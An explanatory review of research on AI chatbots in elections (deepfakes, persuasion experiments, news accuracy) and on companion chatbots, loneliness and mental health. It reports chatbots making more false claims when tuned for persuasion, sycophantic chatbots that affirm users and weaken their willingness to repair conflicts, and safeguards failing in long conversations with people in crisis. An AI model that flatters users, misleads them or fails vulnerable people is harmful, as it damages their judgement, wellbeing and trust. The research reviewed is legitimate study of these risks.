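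In October 2026, shortly before the US midterms, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to write almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven invented journalists, and to place them with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some outlets published them. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the case, along with tests that the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, ran on popular chatbots between February and August. The chatbots consistently argued against conspiracy theories about the election, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced the material themselves.

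The inability to tell real recordings from fakes also helps politicians and other public figures, who can dismiss real but embarrassing footage as AI-generated. Kapoor and Narayanan mention this advantage, known as the "liar's dividend". It grows as the public becomes more aware of deepfakes, so it could be a serious problem even if deepfakes are rare.

### Arguing with voters

Unlike a fake video, a chatbot can reply to a voter's objections. Two large studies published in December 2025 measured how much conversations with chatbots shift political opinions.

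In a study published in *Nature*, Lin and co-authors recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly gave each a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The researchers instructed the chatbots to be respectful and rely on facts. After three rounds of messages, likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Likely Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved 1.51 points towards Trump. The larger shift was about four times the effect of traditional ads tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

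In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. A plausible reason is that most Americans had heard so much about Trump and Harris that a chatbot could tell them little new.

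*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary that *Nature* published with the study, reports that about a third of the chatbots' persuasive effect remained a month later. Chatbots that gave evidence were more persuasive than those that did not. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims.

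### More claims, and more false ones

The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

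In this study, tailoring a chatbot's arguments to each voter's personal details, a common fear, added only about 0.4 points to the shift in opinion. Larger models were more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which differed only in their later training, were 3.5 points apart. Telling a model to give lots of facts and evidence raised the average shift from 8.3 points to 10.6, and worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals.

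Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, mostly with another model whose ratings they compared with those of professional fact-checkers. They then estimated what would happen if someone combined all the most persuasive choices:

| | Average version tested | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
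| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

A person would hear roughly one inaccurate claim from the average version and between six and seven from the most persuasive one. The pattern also appeared within single models. The accurate share of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to focus on facts.

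The chatbots' persuasiveness rose with the number of claims they made, whether or not the claims were true. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told Scientific American that a chatbot starts making things up when it runs out of accurate evidence. The falsehoods therefore seem to be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason the chatbots persuaded people.

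*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor personalised AI messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The personalisation result nearly agrees with that of Hackenburg and colleagues, whose effect of 0.4 points is too small for most experiments to detect. The two studies conflict on conversation, however. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, and their sample is large enough to make that result hard to dismiss.

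### Chatbots against debating champions

Newer models are also more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned British participants to chat by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000. Some were elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues themselves and had eight hours of paid preparation.

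| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under these limits and 37 without them. Participants were also very poor at spotting falsehoods, as those who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

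In September 2026, the researchers asked the participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the earlier *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. These results suggest that a conversation in the last week of a campaign would matter far more than one in the spring.

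### From a survey to the polls

These shifts are differences in average ratings, and an average shift of 4 points can affect an election in very different ways. If 100 people's support for a candidate each rises from 20 to 24, nobody's vote changes. If four of them go from 0 to 100 and the rest don't change, the candidate gains four votes.

The attitudes people report after a conversation are also a poor guide to what they will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested AI's effects on attitudes and actions in experiments with 14,779 people. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the effects on attitudes and actions were not correlated. Signing a petition at the end of an online chat also takes much less effort than going to a polling station weeks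 later.

The biggest difference between these experiments and a campaign is that participants were paid to take part. They knew the AI would try to persuade them, and they stayed for several minutes with no opponent interrupting. A campaign has to find people willing to do this unpaid, and its rivals can use chatbots too. Suppose 10,000 of a state's million voters agree to talk to a candidate's chatbot, and 3% of them decide to switch to that candidate. If a third of those switches last until election day, the candidate gains 100 votes. An advert seen by 500,000 people would gain the same number by winning over one viewer in 5,000. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point, but adverts reach people who never chose to hear them.

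Hundreds of millions of people use ordinary chatbots every week, and some of their questions are about politics. If a popular chatbot leaned slightly towards one side, it could affect many people, whereas a campaign would have to recruit people to use its own chatbot. The experiments do not measure this effect, because their chatbots were instructed to persuade. The first *Science* study suggests that the effect would be smaller per conversation, since instructions and training made a large difference to how persuasive its chatbots were.

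### Talking people out of false beliefs

AI's ability to persuade can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment published in *Science*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The reduction was just as large two months later.

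That effect lasted much longer than the political shifts, most of which had faded within a month. One possible reason is that voters keep hearing new arguments from both sides, whereas a person who learns why a specific piece of evidence is wrong has little reason to return to it. However, the average participant still leaned towards believing the theory after the conversation. People who distrust AI or dislike being challenged are also less likely to have such a conversation outside a paid study.

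A chatbot can correct false beliefs or spread them, depending on its instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories. The Brennan Center found that popular chatbots pushed back against election conspiracies. The finding is reassuring about those products in 2026, but it does not apply to a model that someone has set up to promote such conspiracies.

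### Wrong answers to ordinary questions

Most people who ask a chatbot about an election want information, and their main risk is getting a wrong answer, since nobody has instructed the chatbot to mislead them.

The largest test on news was *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. That figure includes answers with missing or misleading sources (31% of all answers), so it is not the share of answers that were false, although it is often quoted that way. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20%. The broadcasters were judging products that compete with them for readers, though clear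 factual errors would be errors whoever judged the answers.

The study covered news but not questions about how to vote. Errors about voting can do more harm, because a voter who misses a registration deadline may be unable to fix the mistake.

People also tend to ask more than one question. If 20% of answers have a major accuracy problem, someone who asks five unrelated questions has a 67% chance of getting at least one such answer. If the errors cluster in a few topics, such as recently changed rules, fewer people would get a wrong answer, but those people would get several. The broadcasters did not measure how often people get wrong answers from search engines, campaign leaflets or friends, which many would have relied on without a chatbot.

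## Companion chatbots, loneliness and mental health

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) and found that 33% had sought company, conversation or emotional support from AI in the previous year, though only 4% did so daily. Most of the 33% used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Few used companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. The 33% figure is compatible with the tiny share of ChatGPT messages that concern relationships, because most of these people use AI this way only occasionally.

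Lonely people may be the most likely to talk to a chatbot, so several teams have run randomised trials to test whether chatbots ease loneliness or add to it.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The best-known trial comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Chance placed each person in one of nine groups, which combined three formats with three kinds of topic:

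- Format: text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive.
- Topic: a personal prompt each day (such as what they were most grateful for), an impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped technology), or anything they liked.

Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being separated from it) and problematic use (compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life).

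After adjusting for how long people talked, the researchers found that voice users ended the month less lonely and less dependent than text users. People assigned personal topics ended lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. These differences were tiny. For loneliness, they were 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and participants' starting scores had a standard deviation of 0.77.

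Adjusting for time also weakens the randomisation, because it means comparing different kinds of people. Text users talked for 4.4 minutes a day on average and users of the engaging voice for 6.2. A text user who talked for five minutes was therefore keener than average for their group, while a user of the engaging voice who talked for the same time was less keen than average for theirs.

Fang and colleagues also found that heavier use was associated with worse results on all four outcomes. They assigned participants only a daily minimum, and average use ranged from 1 minute to almost 28 minutes a day.

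This pattern could appear even if the chatbot harmed nobody. Suppose 100 participants all start the month with a loneliness score of 2.0. During the month, 20 of them go through a breakup or lose a job, and their scores rise to 3.0 regardless of how much they use the chatbot. Because they have more free time, 15 of those 20 become heavy users, as do 15 of the other 80. The heavy users then average 2.5 and the light users 2.07. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps account for participants who were already lonely, but it would not remove this gap because everyone in the example started at the same score.

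On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month. The trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every group used a chatbot. The researchers point out that holidays or the time of year could have caused both.

### Relief after fifteen minutes

Trials with a no-chatbot group have found that a conversation can make people feel less lonely for a short time. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned people to different activities for 15 minutes in April 2023 and measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale:

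| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot helped about as much as a stranger did. Each row covers only 37 to 58 people, partly because the researchers excluded about half of those they recruited, mostly over a question about the survey that seems to have confused them. The results were similar when those people were included.

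In a second trial, in April 2024, participants talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a comparison group only answered the loneliness questions. Loneliness fell by about 6 points during the average session, and afterwards it was about 5 points lower than in the comparison group. The gap did not widen over the week, so people seem to have got similar relief each day, but the benefit did not build up.

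In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a caring companion chatbot reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for an unemotional assistant running on the same model. Participants said the companion made them feel heard.

The benefit is harder to find over longer periods and against a more demanding comparison. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day for three weeks. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or social health. Fewer than 80 people in each group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an experiment in which daily texting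 with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a supportive chatbot.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a chatbot that tries to build a relationship with the user has different effects from one that avoids doing so. They altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user, while the coldest was formal. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 adults to one version and to either personal conversations or discussions of British politics. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

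The warmer versions were more engaging, but their lead shrank from 11 points on a 100-point scale in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Even so, their users scored 6 points higher both on sadness when conversations ended and on desire for future AI companionship. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and the researchers estimate that typical models released in 2025 were near that level of warmth.

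None of this measurably changed people's emotional or social health. The difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The interval for social health, which includes loneliness, ran from −0.02 to 0.10. These narrow intervals are good evidence that warmth alone does little to the average person's wellbeing within a month.

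People who discussed personal matters with the AI for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with 1,506 people in a separate study who had only one conversation with the AI, the politics group was better off and the personal group was no worse off. This suggests that the personal conversations neither helped nor harmed people, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

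About 23% of participants grew sadder about ending conversations while liking the AI less. Kirk and colleagues call this a signal of dependency and estimate that warm versions of the AI produced one extra case for every 23 users. The signal is based on participants' ratings and is not a diagnosis. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to an AI they had used every weekday for a month.

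### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 AI services.

The two-week break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day break. That would move someone from being lonelier than 50 of every 100 participants to being lonelier than 46. People on the longer break also met more people in person. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of using a chatbot. The longer break did not significantly change mood, general wellbeing or working hours.

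The effect is small and the evidence for it is not strong (p = 0.03). Participants knew which group they were in, and those who expected a break from AI to be good for them may have answered accordingly. They received an $80 bonus for completing the long break and less than $6 for the short one, which may be why 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The difference in dropout alone probably doesn't explain the result. To create a gap of 0.10, the extra people who left the one-day group would have had to improve by about 0.7 standard deviations more than those who stayed.

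Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16, although 29% of participants were missing by then. Among those who shared usage records, usage did not differ significantly between the groups at that point, so it is unclear why the gap persisted.

People who had spent the most time with AI each day gained no more from the break than lighter users, though they should have gained more if chatbot use causes loneliness in proportion to time spent. This is another reason not to read the pattern among heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial as evidence of harm. However, Zhao and colleagues found larger gains among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer.

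No randomized trial has yet followed people for a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and resurveyed 439 of them about 12 months later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently through less contact with people. But some users may have turned to a chatbot after losing human contact, for example because friends moved away. Nearly two-thirds of the original users also did not return, and the researchers' statistical correction for this works only if they correctly modelled who was likely to drop out.

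### Chatbots that agree with their users

Chatbots tend to affirm what their users think, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal problems, such as whether to end a friendship.

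People who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for people who used the neutral version. The two groups spent as much time with others as each other and did not differ in emotional wellbeing. By the end, users of the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. The researchers suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes ordinary conversation seem less satisfying by comparison.

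The loss of satisfaction is relative to a neutral chatbot, so it does not show that people would have been better off with no chatbot. The researchers also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, where agreement is most likely to do harm, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use.

Sycophancy can also affect how people treat each other. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found in experiments that discussing a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to repair the conflict. But they trusted that chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found that 55% of people who tried all three versions preferred the sycophantic one. A company that trains its chatbot on users' immediate ratings could therefore unintentionally make it more sycophantic.

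*Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Luettgau and co-authors in which people talked with a chatbot for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. The advice did not improve their wellbeing.

### A chatbot built for therapy

Therapy chatbots are a separate case because they are built to treat particular symptoms. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College had developed from examples of good therapeutic practice. The 210 adults in the trial had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it unprompted for another four.

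Symptoms had fallen significantly more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group at both four and eight weeks. The usually quoted figures, average reductions of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image, come from Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*.

Those percentages include improvement that many of Therabot's users would have made without it, since people tend to join a trial when they feel especially bad. If the average depression score fell from 20 to 10 with the chatbot and from 20 to 15 on the waiting list, users would have improved by 50%, but the chatbot would account for only half of that improvement.

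A waiting list is also easy to beat. People on it know they are getting nothing yet, while people with the app get daily attention and expect to improve. The trial therefore shows that Therabot was better than waiting, but not that its therapeutic content was the reason. It also did not test the researchers' claim that the results were comparable to those of ordinary outpatient therapy, since no group saw a therapist. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active comparison group.

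*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* describes a pilot with a better design for this purpose, comparing a therapy chatbot with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4o and with a group that only fills in questionnaires. But the participants were not seeking treatment, so the pilot cannot show how well either chatbot treats people who are ill.

Staff monitoring Therabot's conversations stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times. The results may not carry over to an unmonitored app, and are even less likely to apply to companion chatbots. Heinz and colleagues wrote that companions "are not trained or evaluated" for treating clinical symptoms, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

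### How many users are in crisis

Many people in distress use ordinary chatbots anyway. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how many of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of a serious problem:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
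| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |

ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, so 0.15% is about a million people. A person who shows more than one sign can be counted in more than one row.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote definitions of each sign, had outside clinicians review them and used an automated system to flag matching conversations. As the company explains, a system that catches most rare cases will also flag some harmless conversations. If 1,000 of every million users were planning suicide, and the system caught 800 of them but wrongly flagged 700 others, the estimate would be 0.15% when the true share was 0.10%. If the system made no false alarms but missed half the real cases, an estimate of 0.15% would mean a true share of 0.30%.

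Even a perfect count of users in crisis would not measure ChatGPT's effect on people. Many people had suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed, and some now describe those thoughts to a chatbot. The share of users in crisis would rise if chatbots caused crises, but also if people in crisis found chatbots helpful and came back more often.

OpenAI also reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in these areas, meaning those that broke its own guidelines, by 65% to 80%. It did not measure whether fewer users came to harm. Clinicians who rated the replies agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

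### Deaths and lawsuits

Several families have sued over deaths they link to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2024 lawsuit blaming Character.AI for a teenager's suicide, and Denver7 mentioned in October 2025 that a family was suing over ChatGPT's alleged role in a boy's death.

A lawsuit begins as one side's account. If it goes to trial, chat records can show exactly what the chatbot wrote, and internal documents can show what the company knew. This evidence can establish that a safeguard failed. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, and said it was working to make its safeguards reliable in long conversations.

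A court can decide whether a company is legally responsible for one person's death, but its decision does not show how often such deaths happen or whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. Lawsuits are also a highly selective sample, because people who felt better after a conversation have no reason to sue. Some Replika users credit the chatbot with easing their suicidal thoughts. Their accounts should also be treated with caution, because they cannot know what would have happened without it.

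But the trials cannot rule out rare, severe harm either. Suppose chatbots caused one extra death a year for every million users. A month-long trial with 1,000 people would almost certainly record none, yet a billion users would suffer 1,000 extra deaths a year. Individual cases are therefore important evidence of what can go wrong, though they cannot show how often it happens.

### Teenagers

Estimates of how many teenagers use companion chatbots depend on what counts as use. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that up to 70% of American teenagers use them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% used companions for emotional or mental health support. Ibrahim and colleagues put the share who turn to chatbots of any kind for personal support at 12% of American teenagers and more than 20% of young adults. The 70% figure may include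 many teenagers who tried a chatbot out of curiosity but don't confide in one.

These surveys do not measure whether chatbots help or harm teenagers, and the trials offer little guidance because they recruited adults. The average age in the MIT and OpenAI trial was 40. Teenagers are still learning how to make friends and settle arguments, so a chatbot that always agrees could affect them more than adults. A chatbot could also help isolated teenagers when they have no one else to talk to. Nobody has yet tested either possibility in a trial as large and as long as those with adults.
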